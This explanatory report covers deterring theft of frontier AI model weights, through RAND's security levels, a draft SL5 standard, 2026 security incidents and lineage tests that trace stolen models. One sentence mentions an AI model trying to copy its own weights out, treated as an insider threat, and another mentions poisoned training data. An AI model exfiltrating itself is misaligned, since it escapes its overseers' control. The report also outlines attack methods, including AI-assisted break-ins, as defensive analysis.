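# Deterrence by denial versus deterrence by detection for frontier model weights

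## Model weights, how they are taken, and what it means to deter a thief

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Most companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep these files private and sell access to the models' outputs. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it and without the controls the company places on its customers.

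A developer, meaning the company that trains a frontier model and guards its weights, can discourage theft in two ways. Deterrence by denial uses locks, guards and restricted networks to make an attempt likely to fail, or to require too much money or effort to be worth starting. Deterrence by detection makes it more likely that the thief will be exposed and penalized afterwards, through forensic tests on suspicious models and investigations to identify who took the weights.

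### What is in the file

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through many layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Training starts with more or less random weights. The training software compares the model's predictions with real text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. After months of training on trillions of words, the weights together encode what the model can do, though a single weight means very little by itself.

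A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) put the file for a leading model at several terabytes and called removing it "non-trivial but possible".

Nearly everything expensive about training ends up in the model's weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) gave this as the main reason to focus on securing them, since they are the product of computing power, data and algorithmic refinements. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the inputs required to train them, only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024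 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Developers have other secrets, but these are harder to protect. A valuable training technique may fit in a sentence or two, and Toner points out that researchers who change jobs often take such knowledge with them. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, expects that protecting most of it would cost too much. He sees weights as more promising because the files are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even most of the developer's own researchers can do their work by sending requests to the model. Engineers can therefore limit how fast data leaves a data centre and have any multi-terabyte transfer trigger an alarm. The argument is good, but it holds only where someone has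 built the limit and monitors it.

### Why nobody can undo a theft

A thief who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. A stolen painting, by contrast, leaves a gap on the wall, and the police may one day return it. Returning a copy of the weights would not help the developer, which still has its own file and wants the thief to stop having one. No court can establish that, because a thief who deletes a copy in front of witnesses may have another on a drive in a different country.

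A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot disable stolen weights, because the file runs on any sufficiently powerful computers without contacting the developer. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

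The commercial loss from a theft shrinks with time. Brundage, writing in early 2025, thought that no company led its nearest competitor by more than a few months in the main line of language-model development, and a stolen copy becomes outdated as quickly as the original. The potential for harm may decline more slowly, because a model that can help someone break into computer systems keeps that ability after its successor comes out, even if defenders improve in the meantime.

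### Theft, distillation and fine-tuning

Public debate uses "theft" for several different acts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) uses "steal" for acts that include distillation, which is training one model on another model's outputs and does not require copying the weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation".

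To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts through its API (the interface that connects paying customers' software to the model), collects the answers, and uses them to train a model of its own. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google's Gemini Flash models, as Toner notes, are distilled from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper. In 2026, American developers objected to competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes cases in which competitors did this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

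The distiller ends up with different weights from the developer's and still needs chips, staff and a training process. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of that process but cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes not be enough and that an attacker will then still want the actual weights.

The word "extraction" is also confusing because it has two meanings. Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, uses "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation attacks. RAND uses "model extraction" to mean working out the weights themselves from the model's answers, somewhat like solving for unknowns in a system of equations. Researchers have done this for one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, using ordinary API access. The experts RAND interviewed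 disagreed about how hard it would be to go further, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. If extracting a whole model ever becomes practical, it will be harder to distinguish using an API from stealing weights. For now, stealing weights means getting access to the file by breaking into a network, recruiting an employee or entering a building.

In secret fine-tuning, someone who stole a model's weights, or obtained them under a licence that forbids this use, alters them and presents the result as original work. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it behaves. The weights can also be altered by merging them with those of other models, often by averaging, or by compressing the model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits or removing weights that contribute little. All of these are routine engineering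 techniques, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. Because the alteration changes the numbers, a simple comparison of files finds no match. Researchers have therefore built lineage tests, which use statistical comparisons to check whether a suspect model descends from a given one.

These acts leave traces in different places, which affects how well detection can deter them. A distiller has to request every answer from the developer or from a cloud company that hosts the model, and each request can leave a record. Anthropic caught one distillation campaign, which it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A person who steals weights makes one copy and may never touch the developer's systems again. A person who fine-tunes a stolen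 copy can work entirely on private machines, leaving outsiders no chance to notice until the altered model appears in public. So a developer's success in catching distillers is weak evidence that it would catch someone who stole the weights.

### Denial, punishment and the place of detection

The vocabulary comes from the Cold War. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder tried to join two ideas that military writers had mostly treated separately. He used "deterrence" to mean influencing an enemy's intentions so that an attack is less likely, and "defence" to mean reducing the enemy's capability so that an attack does less damage if it comes anyway.

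Snyder also distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, and was the first to do so according to Torsvoll's (2017) review of a reissue of the book. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with unacceptable harm in response, such as nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that it cannot reach its goal, or at least is unlikely to, as when a country positions its troops so that an invader would struggle to take ground. A country can have one without the other, since it may be able to stop an invasion but not to strike the invader's homeland, or the reverse.

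Snyder did not think the line between denial and punishment was perfectly sharp, but the two affect the attacker's thinking differently. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws on a 1959 paper by Snyder to summarise the contrast. Punishment would hurt more than denial, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will come, whereas the attacker can count on meeting denial and can estimate fairly well how much it will hurt.

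Threats of nuclear retaliation were doubted because carrying them out invited retaliation. Threats to punish the theft of weights are open to a more basic doubt, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, count it among the advantages of denial that it does not depend on attribution, or identifying the party responsible, which is often difficult in cyberspace. They add, following Snyder, that the means of denial remain useful once deterrence has failed, since strong security can still stop a thief who was not deterred.

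Detection is part of deterrence by punishment, because a victim cannot punish a theft without knowing that it happened and who did it. Exposure must also have consequences for the thief, even if only lost customers or a damaged reputation. Better forensics will do little to deter a thief who expects to be identified but not punished.

Deterrence depends on what the thief expects. Research reviewed by NSI (2024) indicates that people respond mostly to the perceived risk of punishment, which often differs greatly from the actual risk. Even an excellent forensic method will deter no one if nobody outside the developer has heard of it, though it may still help catch a thief.

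### When a theft is worth attempting

Deterrence theorists have long put this reasoning into symbols. Yamashita reproduces a formula credited to the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence tends to hold when the attacker's expected losses from retaliation outweigh the gains to be had if no retaliation comes. A version for weights needs one change. In George's formula the attacker enjoys the benefit only when retaliation fails to arrive. A thief who has copied a model keeps the copy even after being punished, so the benefit stays in the sum either way. The thief attempts the theft if

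*p*(*B* − *aF*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *B* is the value of the weights to the thief, *a* is the chance that the thief is correctly named and punished after succeeding, *F* is the penalty, and *c* is the cost of trying.

*B* depends on the thief's alternatives. Nobody would pay more for stolen weights than it costs to get an equally good model another way, such as training one, distilling one or downloading one that its developer has released for free. Brundage's goal of making weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate reflects this comparison. A government or company that lacks the chips or the people to train a frontier model has poor alternatives, so *B* is large for it.

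The thief pays *c* whether or not the attempt works. This figure is easy to overestimate for states. RAND warns that an intelligence service reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so another operation costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer.

The word "correctly" matters in the definition of *a* because a penalty on the wrong company does nothing to discourage the real thief, who may even welcome it. *a* also depends on several steps: someone has to notice the stolen model, connect it to the original, identify who took it, and then get a government or a court to act. A weakness in any of these steps keeps *a* low. Capable attackers also try to keep it low. RAND observes that they can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a building, at nearly no risk to themselves.

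*F* covers prison, fines, sanctions, exclusion from markets and embarrassment. Developers can sue or close accounts, but governments control the heavy penalties.

Denial lowers *p* and raises *c*, while forensics raises *a*. Because *a* and *F* are multiplied together, punishment deters only a thief who expects both some chance of being identified and some penalty if that happens. Deterring weight theft also takes a larger penalty than deterring ordinary theft, because the copy is permanent. An art thief who is caught usually loses the painting, but a thief who copies weights can keep them, so the expected penalty has to exceed the full value of the weights minus whatever the thief spends to obtain them.

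The inequality assumes that the thief calculates, and treats a small chance of a huge penalty the same as a large chance of a small one. An angry employee or someone who leaks a model on principle may do neither. The inequality also uses the thief's own estimates of *p* and *a*, which the developer can only guess at.

Detection can mean identifying a stolen model after the theft or noticing an intrusion while it is under way. A lineage test needs a suspect model to examine, so it can provide evidence only after a theft has succeeded. It also needs some access to that model, which outsiders may never get if a state runs the stolen weights inside its own intelligence services. An intrusion alarm can go off while the thief is still looking for the weights or has just begun copying them out. If staff then cut the connection, the alarm has lowered *p*, as denial does. If it also leads to the arrest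 of a thief who got nothing, the risk of that arrest is part of *c*. Alarms are least dependable against the best attackers. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled and usually state-backed groups that stay inside a network, go undiscovered for years. An alarm that late cannot save the weights, though the logs may still help investigators identify whoever took them.

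## Deterrence by denial: the security levels and how far developers have got

How likely a theft is to fail depends on who attempts it. Defences that stop a student with a laptop may barely slow an intelligence service, so calling a developer's weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Companies, officials and journalists now discuss this in terms taken from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of several figures in the previous section. The report sorts attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, lists the methods that could bring them closer to the weights, and grades defences by the strongest attacker each should stop.

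The framework is based largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and then asked them to correct its draft estimates.

### Five classes of attacker and 38 methods

RAND classifies operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one of its five classes. A capable criminal group that tries many companies belongs in the second class, but if it spends months on one target it belongs in the third. States also appear in two classes. The leading ones can run more than 100 operations a year of the fourth class, each comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The fifth class covers the handful of operations that the most capable governments want most, comparable to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public. A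 developer therefore has to guess how much a government wants its particular model, because the government's identity alone doesn't determine which class of operation to expect.

The 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights, fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected server. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND lists distillation among the AI-specific attacks because its report covers mimicking a model as well as copying one.

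Most of these methods have been used in real attacks. RAND listed a method only if RAND found a real case, most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or several experts testified to cases that remain secret. Some methods are inexpensive, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years.

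For every method, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed. They assumed a target with the security of an average technology company, and they counted an operation as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. They gave none of the 38 methods a better than 80 per cent chance for the two weakest classes of attacker. Two methods exceeded 80 per cent for a crime syndicate or an insider, nine for a routine state operation and 20 for a top-priority one.

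The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. RAND suspects its figures for states are too low, because a list of known attacks leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Many of its national security interviewees said the great majority of top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What each level asks of a developer

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker.

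| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; guarded data centres; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
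| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person for sensitive access; decoy systems |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; vetting of investors |
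| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware from extremely reliable suppliers only |

Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Modern cloud providers supply much of SL1. SL2 mostly requires applying familiar security measures to every system, because one neglected server can make the rest ineffective. It also requires the developer to move its copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems. SL2 does not cover employees who steal the weights, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a developer at that level.

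SL3 covers insiders. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and gives everyone else an interface that lets them use the model without copying its weights. This also helps against outsiders, because an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop looks much like that employee. Some of RAND's experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface partly eases this disagreement, because people who lose access to the weights can still use the model.

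At SL4 the developer stops relying on software at the critical points and builds the barriers into hardware. One of these barriers is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. This protects the weights while the model is running, when they have to be decrypted and disk encryption gives no protection. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production.

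RAND worded the definition of SL5 more cautiously than the rest. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Opinions about the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off anyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

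A security level describes the whole system, so it depends on the easiest remaining way to steal the weights. Spending more on software security does not make up for an unguarded loading bay or an engineer whose debts leave them open to bribery. RAND said its lists were a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Journalists now report the levels much like exam marks, which makes them seem more precise than they were designed to be.

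### One method, from amateur to state

A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has found, so no fix exists. Finding and using one is among RAND's 38 attack methods, and the chance of success depends heavily on the attacker's class. It is at most 20 per cent for an amateur operation, 20 to 40 per cent for a lone professional, 60 to 80 per cent for a crime syndicate and above 80 per cent for both kinds of state operation.

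Money explains part of the jump in the middle. RAND illustrates the cost of an attack with a price of $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through Google's Chrome browser. That is 50 times the lone professional's entire budget and half the syndicate's. A state service may already have such a flaw. RAND treats a standing stock of zero-days as a separate method, for which the syndicate's chance of success falls to between 20 and 40 per cent, while that of a top-priority state operation stays above 80 per cent.

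The defence against zero-days, which are flaws nobody has fixed yet, also changes at each level. Prompt software updates start at SL1. They don't stop zero-days, but they remove older flaws that cost less to exploit. At SL2, the developer pays outsiders who report new flaws. At SL3, it assumes the attacker already has a zero-day, so it reduces the amount of software that can access the weights and adds a second, independent layer of security. SL4 requires four independent layers and staff who can find zero-days themselves. SL5 requires eight layers.

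An example with invented numbers shows why the number of layers rises so fast. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting through each layer has a 36 per cent chance of getting through two, a 13 per cent chance of getting through four and a less than 2 per cent chance of getting through eight. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance at each layer still has a 43 per cent chance of getting through eight. These calculations hold only if the layers are independent. Two security products that share a faulty component amount to one layer against an attacker who knows the fault, as do two systems run by the same administrator against an attacker who can bribe that person.

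RAND's estimates also cover only one operation by one attacker. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Denial against a patient attacker therefore depends on noticing failed attempts and fixing the weaknesses they exposed.

### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, version 0.1, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from frontier developers worked on it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the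 document.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at it now. A developer can't build a shielded facility or influence the design of a chip in six months, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

The central network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. At one gigabyte a second, a two-terabyte file could leave in about half an hour. At one megabyte a second, it would take 23 days. A thief could cut that to about six days by first compressing each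 weight to a quarter of its size, but that is still a long time to go unnoticed. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would cripple legitimate work.

The buildings follow some of the rules that the US government applies to rooms for classified intelligence. Staff enter through double-door vestibules that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and shielding keeps the equipment's radio emissions from revealing what it is processing. Employees fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting at each higher level. Only those at the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and they work in pairs.

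Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft for a developer close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more of its model's value from its own research than from sales. The draft depends heavily on this assumption, because its isolated network supports training and internal use, but a model that never leaves the network cannot answer customers over the internet. RAND had assumed the opposite, that frontier models need to be online most of the time, and concluded that protecting a model in commercial service at SL5 would take further research. The draft therefore suits a company that keeps its best model to itself better than one that sells it.

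The draft lists several unsolved problems. Private employers may need some government involvement to vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents. Data brought in from outside could carry hidden attacks on the models trained on it, and no one can yet detect these reliably. It is unclear whether any long-distance link can withstand a top state service, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. If none can, developers may have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

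Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the host computer's main processor instead of the AI chip itself, according to the draft, and chipmakers' commercial security plans exclude physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would obstruct it, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat.

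### What a locked file leaves exposed

If a developer protected only its weights in this way, a rival with enough chips might instead want to know how the model was made. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published on 20 July, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They found 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposed five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five classes of attacker.

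The difference between 44 and 38 matters less than the difference in what a thief has to carry. As Toner observed, a departing researcher can leave with an insight in their head, and bandwidth limits don't stop people from remembering what they saw on a screen. Copies of the insight also sit in documents, chat messages and experimental systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on compartments. The developer limits where a complete insight can be found and tells people only what their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend normal corporate practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate network segments and controls on insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5 the developer may need isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and some measures could require government support. Researchers tend to make progress by talking to one another,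 so these restrictions impede the research the company is trying to protect.

Leaked insights lower *B*, the value of the stolen weights in the previous section's inequality, mainly for a thief that has the chips to train its own model. Strong protection for weights may also lead such a thief to steal insights instead. Attempts to steal the weights could then fall without reducing the developer's overall losses.

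### Where developers stand at the end of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both developers protect themselves, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the grade applies to the companies and not to individual models, so a developer could guard its newest model more closely than the rest.

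Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation because outsiders can't see many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as who can copy what and how many people must approve it. A reviewer without that access could rate a developer's security too high or too low.

But Anthropic's own documents support the same conclusion. Faisal describes an August 2026 risk report in which the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in 2025. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to get there. A company has little to gain by understating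 its own security, so this is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources. The exclusion of insiders also suggests that Anthropic falls short of SL3, because stopping insiders is part of what defines that level. "Just below SL3" is about right if Anthropic meant people such as a senior researcher acting alone, but the company could still meet SL3 if it meant only agents whom a foreign service had recruited and trained.

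The evidence on OpenAI is thinner because it consists of the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement, with no comparable admission from the company. There is less dispute about the lower levels. RAND said in its July report that their measures resemble practices that most frontier developers might already follow.

Three incidents in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how developers' security holds up when someone tests it. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reached private code, according to the headline of International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the break-in was part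 of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes belong to SL2, and this one worked in the sense that the people who found the hole were there to report it. It is still uncomfortable that so small a team got so far, since RAND's third class of attacker is based on ten experienced professionals with months to spend.

In October AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Cathedral said the intrusion took under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme, and Cathedral replied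 that it had followed research standards. Business systems hold different secrets from the servers that store weights, and a developer at SL3 should keep the two well apart. The intrusion gives little evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, though it does show that the supply-chain route RAND listed in 2024 works.

In the third incident, American police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to record conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about this sort of secret, and no control on the weights would have protected it.

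These cases don't establish whether anyone has stolen frontier weights from either company. Two of the three involved people who wanted credit for the intrusion, whereas a state service that got in would keep quiet.

The classes of attacker may be changing. RAND defined them by number of people, time and money, based on what human skill cost in 2024. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a *New York Times* story in which American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, with a tool called Artex that automates attacks. If software can do the work of a dozen specialists, a $10,000 budget buys an attack that used to cost far more, and defences that qualified as SL3 in 2024 would stop fewer attackers today. RAND expected some of this and flagged social engineering, password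 cracking and all five AI-specific methods as likely to change quickly. Defenders can use the same tools to search their own systems, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. This fits the SL4 benchmark, which calls for security staff with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A company can hire such staff more quickly than it can meet the other parts of SL4, including the hardware requirements.

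### Protection that attackers know about

All of this is defence in Snyder's sense. Whether it also deters attackers depends on what they believe and on what they would lose if an attempt failed.

If a government values the weights at $1 billion and expects no punishment, so that *a* is zero, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success, *p*, exceeds the cost divided by the value. For a routine state operation costing $10 million, that threshold is 1 per cent. A developer that cut the chance of success from 50 per cent to 5 per cent would be ten times better defended, but it would not deter the government, because 5 per cent is still above the threshold. If the developer reached SL4 and routine operations became hopeless, the government would have to mount a top-priority operation costing up to $1 billion. At that upper limit, the attempt would not be worthwhile even if success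 were guaranteed. These figures combine RAND's upper limits for budgets with an invented value for the weights, and a service that reused old tools would spend less. Still, the example suggests that denial deters states mainly by forcing them to use a more expensive class of operation, and that improvements within a security level serve mostly as defence.

To be deterred, an attacker must also know about the defences. A company could install strong security in secret, but it would deter no one until someone had tried to breach it and failed. Publishing the details would solve this, but it would also tell attackers which products the developer uses, and therefore which vulnerabilities to buy. RAND accordingly includes secrecy about the sensitive details of the weight security system among the SL4 measures.

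A verified level is one way to publish the strength of a defence without its design. A foreign service that read "An outside team with full access confirms SL4" would expect an attack to take a year and a lot of money, but would not learn where to start. A weak developer's published level, however, would reveal its weakness to attackers. According to the December reports, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably defeat criminals but probably not states. The most capable services presumably had their own estimates already, though less capable ones may have learned something. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the developers say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thought that they should be required to do more. Keeping the ratings secret might remove the public pressure on them to do so.

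A few measures deter theft because the developer announces them. SL3 includes telling employees that the company monitors every interaction with the weights. The announcement reveals almost nothing useful to an outsider, and it gives employees who might be tempted to steal the weights a reason not to. Announcing that some servers are decoys has a similar effect, because a thief who doesn't know which ones are fake must spend time checking and may set off an alarm.

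### What high security costs

Reaching these levels is difficult partly because it takes money. SL3 already calls for a well-funded, elite outside team to attack the company's own systems. Higher levels add specialised hardware and more guards, and then new buildings. RAND warns that the effort rises steeply from one level to the next and that some SL5 measures could take years.

The larger burden is probably slower research. RAND says that SL4 requires significantly more compromise on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Under its benchmark, the company should rank preventing leaks above its other goals. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would most hamper collaboration, both on how much good they would do and on how much they would cost. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can't run new code next to the weights until someone has tested and signed it, which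 would immediately slow a developer that runs hundreds of small experiments a day.

There is now one public example of a developer giving up time partly for security. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). EconoTimes reports that the run will now start in January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic did not say how much of the delay was for security.

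The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate covers only the pace of AI development, not any thefts that better security might prevent. The company would lose more. If Brundage was right that no developer leads its nearest competitor by more than a few months, six weeks is a substantial part of the lead, and a rival that skips the same work doesn't lose that time.

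## What lineage tests can prove about a suspect model

Extra security lowers the chance of theft, but not to zero. If a copy gets out, the developer first has to recognise it, possibly after someone has fine-tuned it and released it under a new name. Lineage tests help by measuring whether a suspect model and a possible parent are more alike than unrelated models would be.

White-box tests compare the two models' weights, or the numbers that pass between their layers as they process a text. The tester needs the suspect's weights file, which anyone can download if its maker has published it. Black-box tests compare the two models' answers to chosen questions, so the tester only needs to be able to query the suspect, for instance through an API. Some APIs also report the model's probability for each possible next word, which researchers call grey-box access. All these tests need the parent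 model for comparison, and if the parent is secret, only its developer can supply it.

### Why a descendant resembles its parent

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and each unit comes to respond to certain patterns in the text. The random weights at the start of training largely determine which unit ends up with which pattern. If a second company trained the same design on the same text from a different random start, its model would have similar units in a different order. Fine-tuning usually changes the finished model only a little, so the 500th unit in a fine-tuned model still responds to much the same patterns as the 500th unit in its parent.

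Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. For each layer, their software pairs the units of one model with the units of the other to get the best overall match, then checks whether paired units sit in the same positions. If the models started from independent random values, the positions match only by chance, as they would in two packs of cards shuffled separately. The test calculates a p-value, the exact probability that independent models would agree at least this well by chance.

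The researchers tried the test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, typically with p-values so small that they reached the lower limit of the computer's number format. One of the descendants, a mathematics model called Llemma, started as a copy of Llama 2 and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also trained two models with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test correctly treated them as independent.

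The p-value is valid as long as the tester trained its own model by one of the usual methods, no matter how the suspect model was made. A developer can therefore rely on a very low p-value without trusting the suspect's maker. A high p-value does not clear the suspect, because a model derived from the developer's can lose the feature that the test measures. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for models of different designs. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it can find shared parts, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

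A low p-value establishes that two models have a common origin. It does not show which came first, and two models descended from the same public parent will also produce a low p-value. A developer has stronger evidence of theft if it trained its model from scratch and never released it, because an outsider's model would have few innocent ways of sharing the same random initialization. Even then, the result does not show who took the weights.

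The one leaked model in the study is Miqu-70B, the Mistral model whose 2024 leak RAND counted. The test traced it to Meta's Llama 2-70B, which shows that the test works on a leaked model. But Miqu was the suspect and its parent was public, so the case provides little evidence about whether a developer could find its own stolen model after a thief had altered it.

### From a similarity score to a verdict

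Most disputes start with a suspicious number that is hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's published analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

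The modelDNA tool is meant to make lineage checks routine. It works on Hugging Face, a website that hosts nearly three million models, more than 60 per cent of which have no documented parent. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes and doesn't require a specialised chip. It always samples the same positions in models of the same shape, so their weights can be compared directly.

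The tool compares the two models in four ways. It measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer and whether that spread rises and falls in the same way through both models. It compares some short lists of numbers that help scale the signals between layers. It directly compares about half a million weights sampled from each type of component. It also compares the spectra of some weight tables, which summarize their overall structure. The direct comparison alone can be very clear. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

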